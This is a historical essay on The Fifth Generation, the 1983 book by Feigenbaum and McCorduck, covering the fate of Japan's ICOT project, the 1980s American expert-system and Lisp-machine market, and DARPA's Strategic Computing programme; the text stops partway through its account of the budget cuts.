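# Edward Feigenbaum's Fifth Generation warning in hindsight, and its use in the debate over a US–China AI race

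## What The Fifth Generation warned of in 1983

In 1983, Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer, published *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*. They described a Japanese government plan to build computers that could reason, and warned that the United States would lose its lead in computing unless it made a plan of its own. People debating whether the United States and China are in an AI race still bring up the warning. Some treat it as a false alarm worth remembering, while others consider the comparison misleading.

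Feigenbaum was among the best-known AI researchers in the United States. His group at Stanford had pioneered expert systems, programs that give advice in a narrow field by applying rules taken from human experts. McCorduck had already written a history of AI research, *Machines Who Think*.

*The fifth generation* (1984), a version of the text of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book printed in the August 1984 issue of the magazine *Creative Computing*, outlines the Japanese plan. Japan announced it in October 1981. The government planned to spend about $450 million in seed money over a decade, and expected the participating companies to match that sum and perhaps double it. The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), sponsored by Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), opened in Tokyo on 14 April 1982 to run the work. The computers of the 1990s were to converse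 in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, learn, and make decisions.

Engineers had distinguished the earlier generations of computers by their components, from vacuum tubes to dense microchips, but the fifth was to differ in what the machines did. John McCarthy, a Stanford colleague of Feigenbaum's who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", explained the design in *The Fifth Generation* (1983), a review for the magazine Reason. The Japanese planned to use logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine derives the answers, with many processors working in parallel.

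### Expert systems and the knowledge principle

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, shows what an expert system does. One of its rules runs roughly like this in English:

> If the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), and it is rod-shaped, and it grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

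MYCIN works backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it finds rules that end in an identification and checks their conditions, asking the doctor for any fact it cannot work out from other rules. The 0.6 is a certainty factor. *Details of the Consultation System*, a chapter on MYCIN's design, describes this as a number from -1 to +1 that sets the strength of an inference. If the doctor is sure of the stain and the shape but puts only 0.8 on the third condition, the program multiplies 0.8, the lowest of the three values, by 0.6 and records *Bacteroides* at 0.48. Other rules can then raise or lower that figure.

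This procedure also works outside medicine, once someone replaces the rules about bacteria with rules about the new subject. The hard part is getting the rules. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), Feigenbaum called the person who does this a knowledge engineer, someone who acquires experts' knowledge, represents it in a program, and uses it to construct and explain lines of reasoning.

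Feigenbaum drew from such programs what he called the knowledge principle, the thesis that intelligent behaviour comes mainly from specific knowledge and less from general reasoning power. Lenat and Feigenbaum later wrote in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) that a program must know a great deal about the world in which it operates to perform a complex task well. The book's warning depends on this principle. If knowledge is the scarce ingredient, a country that organises to collect it, and builds machines fast enough to reason over large amounts of it, could overtake one with cleverer researchers.

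### How the book came about

In her memoir *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) recalls that the idea for the book came out of a telephone call with Feigenbaum in the spring of 1982. She was complaining about another book project that was collapsing, and he told her that the Japanese were putting big resources into the next generation of AI and might leap ahead. Her agent sent a proposal to sixteen publishers and held an auction on 31 March, which Addison-Wesley won. She thought the timing was good because AI was getting more public notice and several books had just come out on how much better the Japanese were than Americans at manufacturing and trade.

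She and Feigenbaum visited ICOT that summer. They found forty researchers at long tables in a big room, with a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and a few terminals in a corner. The director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, was in his mid-forties and had insisted that everyone else be under thirty-five. His hardware committee proposed building the first prototype in two years, which its members already thought reckless, and he told them to try for eighteen months.

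Eight electronics firms supplied researchers, and their enthusiasm varied. NEC was determined to make the project succeed. McCorduck writes that at Hitachi the visitors heard that MITI had "made them do it". The company saw itself as a follower of IBM and would take up AI willingly once IBM did. She writes that "the whole thing seemed to me terribly fragile," despite Fuchi's will and the talent of his staff.

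She published that remark thirty-seven years after the visit, when the project's outcome was known, so it calls for some caution. But the text from the time partly supports it. Feigenbaum and McCorduck reported that a minority of ICOT's researchers came from firms that expected an international embarrassment and had sent people only under duress, and that the discontent was bad enough for a delegation to ask Fuchi to deal with it. They still drew a hopeful conclusion, describing Fuchi as a man who could make something out of nothing by force of will.

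### The argument in four claims

Stripped down to what later events could bear out or refute, the book's argument comes to this:

1. Knowledge held in machines will be a main source of national wealth and power. Nations had grown rich on land, labour and capital, and Feigenbaum and McCorduck held that wealth would now come to depend on information, knowledge and intelligence. They expected the new machines to raise the productivity of professionals by orders of magnitude, and Japan to package and sell knowledge as other countries sell energy or food. McCarthy's summary in Reason is easier to test: knowledge engineering will dominate computing by the 1990s.

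2. Japan's project will largely meet its goals. The authors called it a gamble with better odds than sceptics allowed. They thought the technology would give Japan an "unequivocal advantage" over the rest of the world, perhaps by the middle of the 1990s.

3. The United States will lose its lead in computing without a national effort of its own. The book put the American lead at two to three years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race* (1983), and said that the country was squandering it "at the rate of one day per day." Taken literally, that has Japan drawing level by about 1986.

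4. Defence needs the same technology. The authors described the smart weapons of 1982 as wind-up toys next to what would be possible in a decade, and pointed to a recent air battle in which Israel shot down seventy-nine Syrian aircraft without loss, a feat of human battle management that they said computers would take over. They did not want the technology to "slip away to the Japanese", whom they thought casual about secrecy. These passages survive in a long review in The New York Review of Books by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT.

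The second claim is harder to test than it looks. *The Fifth Generation* said that even partial success would carry Japan to a position of distant leadership in the world's information business. Schlossstein (1983), in a newspaper review, reports that the book also predicted enormous spin-offs even if the Japanese never built the machines. Given both provisions, almost no technical result in Tokyo could have shown the alarm to be mistaken. The claims about dates and the American lead could more easily have been proved wrong.

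*The Fifth Generation* closes by urging the United States to act "at once", but leaves the form of the plan open. Earlier it sets out five options, which the Christian Science Monitor lists: do nothing and muddle through, form industrial consortia, set up a joint venture with the Japanese, concentrate on software, or found a national laboratory for knowledge technology. It strongly favours the laboratory. Reviewers disagreed about how large an effort this implied. Weizenbaum thought the book was asking for something on the scale of the moon landing, as did Birss in *Computers that think in Japanese?* (1984), a review in a New Zealand newspaper. McCarthy thought it "properly cautious" about the kind of project it called for.

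The list also included a joint venture with Japan. Feigenbaum and McCorduck said they had resisted calling the situation a crisis, and they invited Americans to join the Japanese and others in an adventure. COMPUTE! (1983), a home-computer magazine, described the book as a call to arms but denied that it was a "scare" book meant to erect trade barriers. Other readers focused on the contest. Sir Clive Sinclair, the British electronics manufacturer, endorsed the book with the words "If we lose, we are out of the game". The American computer designer Gordon Bell wrote in *Challenges in Generating the Next Computer Generation* (1985) that "we knew we were in a race" from the Japanese announcement itself, though he complained that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had not charted the racetrack.

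### What the critics said

Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, and had since become the best-known critic of AI within computer science. In his review of 27 October 1983, he expected the Japanese to produce impressive machines within ten years, but "nothing radically in advance of American designs." He thought the prospects of anything like full success were very dim if words such as "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings. He based this on the field's record, citing a 1958 claim by two of its founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell. They had written that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that in the visible future these machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people apply their minds. A quarter of a century later, Weizenbaum found that ambition as absurd as ever.

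Weizenbaum spent most of the review objecting to a world in which robots keep old people company and machines replace doctors, to research that would probably end in weapons, and to the presentation of AI development as a race between nations that one of them will win. "Are there really no choices other than that 'we' win or lose?" he asked in The New York Review of Books. He wanted a debate about what the extra productivity was for and who would gain or lose from it.

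Weizenbaum overstated his case when he said that Feigenbaum and McCorduck gave none of the "other compelling reasons" they had promised for an American project besides defence. Their case rested on trade and productivity from its first pages, and he himself mentioned the fear of losing a market. His criticism of their scholarship was better founded. They had cited a "long argument" by the mathematician John von Neumann that computers would never be intelligent, and Weizenbaum knew of no such publication. In an exchange of letters with him that December, Feigenbaum and McCorduck joked that the robot companion had been an obvious "sendup" and did not answer the von Neumann charge.

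Weizenbaum also told readers that Feigenbaum had cofounded two companies that sold AI software. The participant list in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2019), the transcript of a meeting of expert-systems pioneers, gives his affiliations as IntelliGenetics (later IntelliCorp) and Teknowledge. An American rush into knowledge engineering would have helped both firms. That does not make the warning false, and few Americans knew the Japanese project as well as Feigenbaum did, but it is a reason to look for the same judgment from someone with less to gain.

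McCarthy nearly fits that description. He was not hostile to AI and had visited ICOT himself. In Reason, he called building parallel machines for logic programming "a straightforward engineering task" and had little doubt that it would succeed. He was much more doubtful that the project could shift the main use of computers to the intelligent processing of knowledge within ten years, because some of the goals required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. He himself worked on common sense, the everyday knowledge that people bring to any problem. When he asked who at ICOT was working on it, he was told "no-one", and he doubted that engineers on three-year loan from computer companies were the right people to try.

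McCarthy also disliked the grander versions of the proposed remedy. He argued that the Apollo programme could follow a precise plan, and cut everything outside it, because it did not depend on new science. In AI, nobody could say in advance which research would matter. A single government plan might go to the group with the best political skills, and McCarthy recalled that the approach behind modern integrated circuits had failed to win government support in 1960. He preferred to have researchers propose their own goals and compete for money, and he welcomed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium that American companies had just set up in Austin, Texas. He called it apocalyptic to talk, as people in the West did, of a battle to the death that only one computer industry could survive.

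Events could test many of these claims. ICOT's ten-year schedule set a date for judging whether its hardware had surpassed American designs and whether McCarthy's split between the engineering and the science had held up. The belief that only one country's computer industry could survive could be checked in the same way. McCarthy's case against a central plan was harder to test, since a disappointing result in Japan could have other causes and the United States might never try the alternative in a pure form. Weizenbaum's deeper objections were moral. He would have thought a robot companion for the old just as wrong if it had worked perfectly, and an American victory would not have answered his question about who pays.

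## What Japan's project built, and how it ended

When ICOT's ten years ended in 1992, its engineers had built fast parallel machines much like those they had promised, but Japan's computer manufacturers did not adopt them. McCarthy, who had trusted the engineering more than the science, had expected something like this. The machines met their speed target but found few users. The reasons are harder to settle, but part of the explanation is what the target measured.

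### Logic as the machine's language

A whole logic program can fit on two lines. Here is one in Prolog, the best known of the logic programming languages:

```
steel(hinge).
rusts(X) :- steel(X).
```

The first line states the fact that the hinge is steel. The second states the rule that any X rusts if X is steel. When asked whether the hinge rusts, the machine searches for a line that could settle the question, finds the rule and replaces X with "hinge". It then checks whether the hinge is steel, finds the fact in the first line and answers yes. The programmer wrote the two statements but did not specify these steps.

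Each match between a question and a fact or rule counts as one logical inference, so this answer took two. Researchers rated their systems in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. David Warren, a computer scientist at Bristol University, reviewed the project for ICOT in June 1992. His report, *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (FGCS stands for Fifth Generation Computer Systems), put the best Prolog performance at the time of the announcement at 40,000 LIPS. At that speed, a system could answer the question about the hinge 20,000 times a second, but a program with many rules may explore a lot of dead ends before it finds an answer.

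ICOT's planners wanted to explore them at the same time. If the rule about rust had a second condition, that the object stands outdoors, one processor could check the steel while another checked the location. Where several rules might answer the same question, different processors could try different rules. Logic programming would thus connect knowledge-based programs to parallel hardware. Kowalski (1982) reproduced a diagram of this idea that ICOT's Koichi Furukawa had shown at a workshop in Sweden that March. According to Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993), which relays an account by Furukawa, the target was a prototype with a thousand processors running at 100 million to 1 billion LIPS. The lower figure was 2,500 times the speed Warren gives as the best of the day.

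Prolog itself was an obstacle. It tries rules one at a time, going back to try another when one fails, and Furukawa called its lack of concurrency a serious problem. His colleague Kazunori Ueda designed a replacement, Guarded Horn Clauses, in which each rule opens with a test called a guard. Once a guard succeeds, the machine commits to that rule and discards the alternatives, so the processors don't have to track paths they might need to return to. ICOT based its working language, KL1, on this design. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* (1992), Keith Clark of Imperial College London recalls believing that he, Steve Gregory and Ehud Shapiro had helped persuade ICOT to adopt this kind of language during visits in 1983.

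The change left programmers with more to do. Prolog automatically searches for one solution to a problem, or for every solution. KL1 had no built-in search, and Warren pointed out that its users also had to specify how a program should run in parallel. Much of the appeal of logic programming had been that the machine would handle such things.

### The machines and their speeds

ICOT began with the Personal Sequential Inference machine, or PSI, a workstation that made one inference at a time. Its processor filled more than ten circuit boards in the first model and three in the second. ICOT then built Multi-PSI, a parallel prototype made from PSI processors and a new network controller. It let researchers write parallel programs before the final hardware existed.

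The final machines were the Parallel Inference Machines, or PIMs. ICOT developed five models to compare different designs, and *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* lists their maximum sizes. The largest, PIM/p, could hold 512 processors, about half the thousand in the plan. PIM/m and PIM/c could hold 256 each, and two experimental models 16 each. The machines ran PIMOS, an operating system written mostly in KL1.

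*What is PIM?*, ICOT's own description, puts the speed of each processor in the two main models at 300,000 to 600,000 inference steps a second, and that of a full PIM/p at about 250 million. These figures come from "append", a tiny program that joins two lists by repeating one simple step, so they are best read as peak speeds. At these speeds, each processor was roughly ten times as fast as the best Prolog system of 1981. The rest of the gain over that system came from using hundreds of processors.

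Warren credited ICOT with more than 100 million LIPS and called the result "quite remarkable", given that large parallel machines hardly existed when the project began. He added that an inference in KL1 was not quite as powerful as one in Prolog. Sten-Åke Tärnlund of Uppsala University had the same reservation, writing in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* that "these LIPS may not quite be the original LIPS", though he still thought ICOT had more than reached its target. ICOT had reached the bottom of its target range, using inferences that were each somewhat less powerful than the original measure assumed. That was still an engineering success, and a larger one than many of the project's critics acknowledged.

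### Dates and money

Accounts date the project's end anywhere from 1992 to 1995. The original plan had three stages, lasting three, four and three years. ICOT held its closing conference in Tokyo on 1–5 June 1992, by which time its staff had grown from about 40 researchers to about 200, according to Michard (1992) in the journal AI Communications. But MITI had added a year to the last stage for evaluation and improvements, and the main project ran until March 1993. A two-year follow-on began that April, mainly to move KL1 and its software onto ordinary Unix workstations. KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, a chapter of an online history of AI, dates ICOT's closure to March 1995, when the follow-on was due to end.

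On 5 June 1992, The New York Times reported that the project was "fizzling to a close". Watkins reprints the story in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The Japanese government had just offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. Fuchi, ICOT's director, remarked that people had called the project reckless ten years earlier and now criticised it for missing its grand goals.

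The total cost was ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, according to Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. Furukawa's figures agree closely: about ¥8 billion for the first stage, ¥22 billion for the second, ¥21 billion for 1989 to 1991 and an estimated ¥3.6 billion for the added year. In yen, the government spent little more than half of what it had announced and Feigenbaum and McCorduck had reported. The announced $450 million was worth about ¥100 billion in 1981, when a dollar bought about 220 yen. The dollar totals are close only because the yen then rose steeply, and Ishikawa converts at 130 yen to the dollar. All the money in Furukawa's yearly budgets came from MITI. The companies lent staff and worked as subcontractors, but these budgets show none of the matching funds that the announcement had led people to expect.

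### Feigenbaum's own reckoning

In 1993, Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe, another American AI researcher, published an evaluation of the project, *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*. They gave the speed of ICOT's system as 150 million LIPS, within the planned range, and called KL1 an excellent system for logic programming on parallel machines. But ICOT had built applications only as demonstrations, and nobody had put them into regular use. Feigenbaum and Shrobe blamed the manufacturers' disenchantment on the lack of a stream of applications that computer customers found effective and on the exclusive use of a language outside the mainstream.

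Little came of the plan for machines that could converse and understand speech. ICOT wrote a language-understanding program, DUALS, and showed work on language analysis at the end of the project. Even Philip Treleaven of University College London, who considered the project a major success, conceded in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992) that some of the estimates for speech had been over-ambitious.

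*The Fifth Generation* warned in 1983 that even partial success would put Japan far ahead in the world's information business. Feigenbaum and Shrobe found what could fairly be called partial success, but Japan did not gain that lead.

Feigenbaum did find Japan doing well with AI, but mostly in its companies. In March 1992 he led a panel to 19 Japanese sites for two US government research agencies, the National Science Foundation and DARPA. The panel's report, *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues, 1994), first came out in May 1993. In a talk about it in February 1994, he cited Sekisui Heim, a maker of modular houses. The company had learned about expert systems in 1984, bought a majority share in a small AI firm and invested about $3.5 million in making its manufacturing more efficient. Stanford University News Service's *Japan's use of artificial intelligence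 equals U.S.* reported that the company estimated it was now saving about $8 million a year.

The panel judged that the United States still led in basic research on expert systems, but that Japan had caught up in applications, relative to the size of its economy, and was adding them faster. It also judged Japan to be ahead in building expert systems into other software and consumer products. Feigenbaum credited large manufacturers such as Hitachi and Fujitsu, which sold and supported the tools, while American computer makers left that work to small software firms. Hitachi had been one of the reluctant members of the national project.

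These findings partly support the book's first claim, that organised knowledge would pay, but they offer little support for its claim about the national project. Companies like Sekisui Heim could not have been using ICOT's applications, since ICOT had deployed none. ICOT did help spread the idea. In 1986 it set up an AI Center with a government-backed computing centre to study and promote the technology. But the centre's staff, in an account relayed by Kahaner, were less enthusiastic than Feigenbaum. They described companies trying out expert systems and cited a worry that AI would not spread further until better development methods existed. Feigenbaum was also assessing a field he had helped to found, and his remark that the American situation was "good but getting worse" closely resembles his warning of a decade earlier.

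### The evaluators

Much of the other evidence comes from a closed workshop that ICOT held on 3 June 1992, during its closing conference. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) lists Fuchi himself as chairman and describes the foreign guests as scientists who had cooperated with the project and encouraged it. The guests had reasons to judge the project favourably. Clark declared a "vested interest" because he had helped invent the type of language that ICOT used. Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist who had invented another forerunner of ICOT's language, described the workshop as psychological warfare by a "Logic Programming Mafia" against two MITI officials, with speaker after speaker urging them to keep ICOT alive. Shapiro (1992) conceded that the speakers' opinions might be sensible, since they had agreed without coordinating.

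Some of the same people contributed to *The Fifth Generation Project* (Shapiro, Warren and colleagues, 1993), a collection of personal essays published the next year in Communications of the ACM, a leading computing magazine. Shapiro, Warren and Evan Tick, another of the guests, wrote alongside Fuchi, Furukawa and other participants. Their praise deserves somewhat less weight and their criticisms more, because they were sympathetic to the project and several hoped to go on working with it.

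### Why so few people used it

The most common explanation is that ordinary chips caught up. Warren wrote that by 1992 advanced general-purpose processors at least matched ICOT's PSI machines, and he thought commercial parallel computers might come close to the PIMs once someone ported the software. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who had installed PSI workstations there, asked whether special hardware gave knowledge-based systems any performance advantage, and answered "NO" in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* (1992).

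Furukawa estimated that the number of logic gates on a chip quadrupled every three years, which comes to about a hundredfold increase over the life of the project. A company with a mass market could pay for new designs continually, while ICOT had to develop each generation for a handful of machines. The same disadvantage hurt the American makers of Lisp machines. By December 1994, ICOT's own researchers were measuring the PIMs against KL1 on Unix workstations in *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (Kumon and Hatazawa, 1994).

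Hardware cannot be the whole explanation, though. Alain Michard of INRIA, the French computer science institute, watched most of the demonstrations at the conference. They worked, but he thought people had developed similar applications on more traditional equipment, and he saw no clear sign of what ICOT's system added (Michard, 1992, *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*). A customer who sees no added benefit has little reason to want the software, whatever chip it runs on.

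Critics of KL1 disagreed about what was wrong with it. Feigenbaum and Shrobe objected that Prolog and its relatives lay outside the mainstream. Warren believed in logic programming and complained that ICOT had moved too far from it. He found KL1 too low-level for most users, yet too high-level to serve as the base for everything else. In *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, Seif Haridi and Siwert Sundström of the Swedish Institute of Computer Science likewise wrote that restoring Prolog's features was vital for building knowledge-processing tools. The two complaints imply opposite remedies, since on Feigenbaum and Shrobe's view even a better logic language would have struggled to find customers. Warren's own group was building a rival system that kept Prolog's search, so he too had something at stake.

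Feigenbaum's knowledge principle suggests a further explanation. Making a machine reason thousands of times faster does not give it more knowledge, so the bottleneck would be collecting the large store of knowledge it needs. Hervé Gallaire, who had directed a similar laboratory for three European computer companies, found ICOT's knowledge-base work less solid than the rest. In *Report on FGCS Project*, he described Quixote, its main knowledge-representation system, as complex and in need of more testing, and he warned more than once that speed was not the answer to everything. Warren thought that ICOT had put too much effort into hardware and operating systems, at the expense of the knowledge-processing software that had been the point of the project.

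This is a plausible account of why fast inference did not lead to machines that converse and learn. The project cannot confirm it, because ICOT did not try the alternative of putting most of its money into knowledge. The account is also awkward for *The Fifth Generation*, which had treated building fast inference machines as a large part of the threat.

The way MITI set up the work also drew criticism. Warren thought that ICOT was doing basic research within a framework meant for industrial development, with fixed phases, hardware to deliver, and most of its staff on three-year loans from companies. ICOT's own *R&D History of the FGCS Project* claims more flexibility, with detailed plans drawn up only at the end of each stage. The switch away from Prolog shows that large changes were possible, but the commitment to building special machines remained, and Shapiro noted that the development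 schedule left little time for applications. ICOT's staff also wrote those applications themselves, in what he called "an artificial setup", instead of leaving them to the people who needed them. Sekisui Heim, by contrast, had begun with a problem in its own factories.

### The case for the defence

Wolfgang Bibel of the Technical University of Darmstadt called the project "an outstanding success", while admitting that readers might think him biased. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) accepted that an economist would have to call it a total failure, since its economic impact so far was "probably close to zero". He thought basic research should instead be judged by how the world differed from one without the project. One difference he cited was that hundreds of young Japanese researchers had gained up-to-date training and contacts abroad. The New York Times, which was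 critical of the project, put the number of engineers trained at hundreds or perhaps thousands. Gallaire expected Japanese industry to draw heavily on these people once it started to build parallel systems.

Almost all the evaluators also agreed that Japan had gained standing in computer science. Several credited the project with prompting other countries to start research programmes of their own. Training and prestige were real returns on about ¥54 billion, but they were much smaller than the ones Feigenbaum and McCorduck had warned Americans about. A university programme might have produced the same training and prestige without building five kinds of computer.

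Some defenders argue that ICOT was too early. Warren thought it inevitable that parallel computers would become the norm, and they did. Ordinary laptops now have several processor cores, and AI systems run on chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Specialised hardware has also come back, but it mostly runs neural networks, which learn from examples instead of relying on rules written by people. Treleaven argued in 1992 that ICOT had no alternative to logic when it started, because neural networks were then "a good seven years away". After reading the plans for MITI's next venture, the Real World Computing project, he thought that replacing every reference to logic in the Fifth Generation plan with one to neural networks would produce something almost identical.

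## What became of the American AI boom and Strategic Computing

The American AI companies of the 1980s were in trouble well before ICOT closed. From about 1987, the market for Lisp machines collapsed, many sellers of expert systems failed, and the Pentagon began to cut back its AI projects. People in the field call such a sharp fall in AI funding and commercial interest an AI winter, though the term fits some parts of the business much better than others.

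### Lisp machines

Lisp, which McCarthy had designed in the late 1950s, was the main language of American AI research. A Lisp program mostly handles lists of symbols, creating and discarding them as it runs, and checks the type of its data at each step. General-purpose computers did this slowly in the 1970s, and a researcher usually had to share one with many others. A Lisp machine was a single-user workstation whose circuits checked data types while calculating and helped reclaim memory that the program had finished with. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, promoted the machines in the 1970s, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that the agency commissioned and later stopped supporting.

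Buyers also got unusually good programming tools. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of that history, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes reading many magazines of the period and trying a Lisp machine's operating system. Gwern found the text editors and documentation tools impressive, but the AI programs of the time much less so.

Symbolics, founded in 1980 by people from MIT's AI laboratory, was the best-known maker of Lisp machines. Its sales peaked at roughly $100 million a year in the mid-1980s, then fell quickly, and the company filed for bankruptcy protection in 1993.

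By about 1987, cheaper workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems could run Lisp well enough for most purposes. Sun sold to engineers of every kind, which gave it the same mass-market advantage that undercut ICOT's machines. A firm that had finished writing an expert system also had little reason to buy a Lisp machine for every office that wanted to use it. An essay from the Good Science Project, an American group concerned with how science is funded, reports that even the DARPA contractors that built an expert system for fighter pilots used Sun machines as well as Symbolics ones. By late 1989 they had rewritten programs in faster languages.

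### Expert systems in use

Expert systems were expensive for a different reason, the labor of writing and maintaining their rules. MYCIN's 475 rules took twenty person-years to produce, or about 24 per person-year, according to a passage from Roland and Shiman that Gwern reprints. A medical program also needs new rules when new drugs come out. Each addition can change conclusions that the program used to reach, so whoever makes it has to understand how the other rules fit together. According to Software Memories' *AI memories*, a set of recollections of the business, a good product could handle hundreds of rules easily, but thousands were a real test and few systems had that many.

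The programs also worked badly in situations their builders had not foreseen. MYCIN had rules about bacteria but no general knowledge of what a patient or a hospital is, so it could not detect when a case lay outside its competence. Feigenbaum later conceded that the first generation of products had been narrow, brittle and isolated.

The best evidence of what happened to individual systems comes from *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995). Gill traced by telephone an important subset of the systems listed in a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. By 1992, about a third were thriving, and companies had abandoned most of the others or let them fall into disuse.

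Gill thought most of these systems were abandoned for managerial reasons rather than because of poor technical performance or disappointing returns. Users had not accepted the system, its developers had left, the move from development to maintenance had gone badly, or the company had changed its priorities. Some of these reasons look at least half technical, however. If a program is abandoned when its developer leaves, one likely reason is that nobody else can safely change the rules. Feigenbaum's knowledge principle would lead one to expect this, since somebody has to keep paying to update the knowledge.

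Many expert systems did justify their cost. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* lists 440 that publications from those years described as in use. Some cut a task from days to minutes. But people seldom write articles about their failures, so the survey cannot show how common such results were.

### How far the market collapsed

The US Commerce Department assessed the industry for Congress in its *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994). It estimated that AI vendors' revenues more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, and that 70 to 80 per cent of the Fortune 500 used AI to some degree. But hardly any vendors were making money from it. Four listed vendors together lost $106 million on revenues of $473 million over those six years. Dozens of vendors entered and left the market, and even the largest sold less than $50 million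 of AI in 1993.

Gill mentions a forecast of a $4 billion market that proved too high by a factor of about ten. This fits the department's estimate of $350 million for expert systems in North America in 1993, nearly half developed in-house. The doubling also starts from 1988, when the Lisp-machine slump had already begun, so it shows little about how far the industry had fallen by then.

Customers were more optimistic than vendors. At the start of 1990, the trade newsletter Expert Systems Strategies reported that companies using the products had grown steadily more confident over three years, although most of their computing departments were still sceptical. Research funding also held up. The Commerce Department put total spending on AI research at just over $200 million a year from 1990, about three-quarters of it federal, with a declining share for basic research.

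The market for Lisp machines collapsed. The market for expert systems grew, but most sellers did badly and it was far smaller than investors had hoped.

### Where Strategic Computing came from

DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993. The origins of the plans predated Japan's Fifth Generation project, but DARPA partly sold the program as America's answer to it.

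Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had been trying to increase its budget since taking the job in 1979. Congress and a sceptical DARPA director had squeezed basic research in the 1970s, and Kahn believed that microchips, parallel computers and AI were all close to major advances. Roland and Shiman write that his idea for a large new initiative reached Robert Cooper, the agency's new director, in the autumn of 1981, as Japan was unveiling its project. They call the timing a coincidence. Cooper came to believe that the Japanese project was no major threat to the United States, but the project gave him "a potent political lever" for getting new money.

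In his first written proposal, in September 1982, Kahn asked for about $650 million to $730 million over six years. He justified the amount by the danger that Japan would overtake the United States in AI, "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field." By the draft of May 1983, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the threat. Since the planners could replace one country with the other between drafts, neither is likely to have been the main reason for the plan.

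Some of the fear of Japan was sincere. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, recalled that when he learned of the Japanese plan he "got on the horn and started screaming" at company presidents and defence officials. Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, was also worried. The Japanese plan probably made Strategic Computing larger and helped it win approval sooner. *The Fifth Generation* can have played only a supporting part, because Kahn had written his proposal before the book came out.

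Private industry and other governments reacted too. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, the consortium that McCarthy had welcomed, spent about $300 million in its first eight years. Britain set up the five-year Alvey programme, which cost about £350 million. The European Community started ESPRIT, which paid for joint research across its member countries.

Kahn and Cooper disagreed about how to run an American program. Kahn wanted to fund the underlying technology and see what it made possible. Cooper thought Congress would pay only for specific products with deadlines, and he prevailed. The October 1983 plan promised a robot vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy.

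The vehicle was to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The planners calculated that it would need an expert system that had about 6,500 rules and applied 7,000 a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The planners scheduled such advances up to 1993, and had admitted in an earlier draft that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs." In 1984 the computer scientist Severo Ornstein and his co-authors called the program a mixture of naivety, unwarranted optimism and the usual exaggeration of scientific proposals. Salisbury (2020) thinks this description is apt in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*.

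### The three showcase applications

Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager behind the robot vehicle, had asked vision researchers what it could achieve and by when. He told Roland and Shiman, in an interview that the Good Science Project quotes, that he found their answers too conservative and added about 20 per cent. The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the contract. At the first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle followed about 1,000 metres of obstacle-free road in about 1,000 seconds, a slow walking pace. It later reached 20 kilometres an hour on a longer course.

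Despite these results, the vision program behaved differently from one day to the next. Shadows, tracked-in dirt and fresh asphalt patches caused it to make errors, as did the low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the road surface. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the test road but not in a parking lot. The engineers spent so long preparing for each demonstration that they had little time to develop better methods. The Army had also never seen much need for the vehicle. DARPA dropped the milestones after a critical review in November 1987 and cancelled the project the following April.

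The pilot's aid combined five expert systems, covering subjects such as tactics and the state of the aircraft. In March 1988 it dealt with a stuck fuel valve and advised on evasive action in a simulated flight, but it needed 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of flying. More computing power could fix the slowness, but it was harder to stop the five systems from giving the pilot conflicting advice, or to get them to recognise another aircraft's manoeuvres and predict where they would lead. By about 1991 it was clear that the system would not reach a cockpit. Two of the Air Force officers in charge wrote that "the program often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design."

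The Navy's system did much better. In 1985 DARPA's contractors installed their computers in a room near the operations centre at Pacific Fleet headquarters in Pearl Harbor, and fed them the same data the staff were using. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what was wrong with it. By 1987 the system could cut planning tasks that had taken fifteen hours to as little as 90 minutes. The Navy, like the house-builder Sekisui Heim in Japan, had a specific job to do, and the people who did that job helped shape the program.

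DARPA had also hoped for a general-purpose expert system that would serve all three applications. It gave contracts for this work to IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, the two companies Feigenbaum had helped found. Neither delivered the system, and the contractors on the applications had to write specialised software instead.

### Cuts and disappearance

Money was already getting tight by then. At the end of 1985 Congress took $47.5 million from DARPA's budget, and a new law to reduce the federal deficit brought further cuts across the Pentagon. Saul Amarel, who took over DARPA's computing office that year, doubted that AI developed for one purpose would transfer to another. According to Salisbury, he gave the example of a vision system built to steer a vehicle, which would not work on an assembly line.

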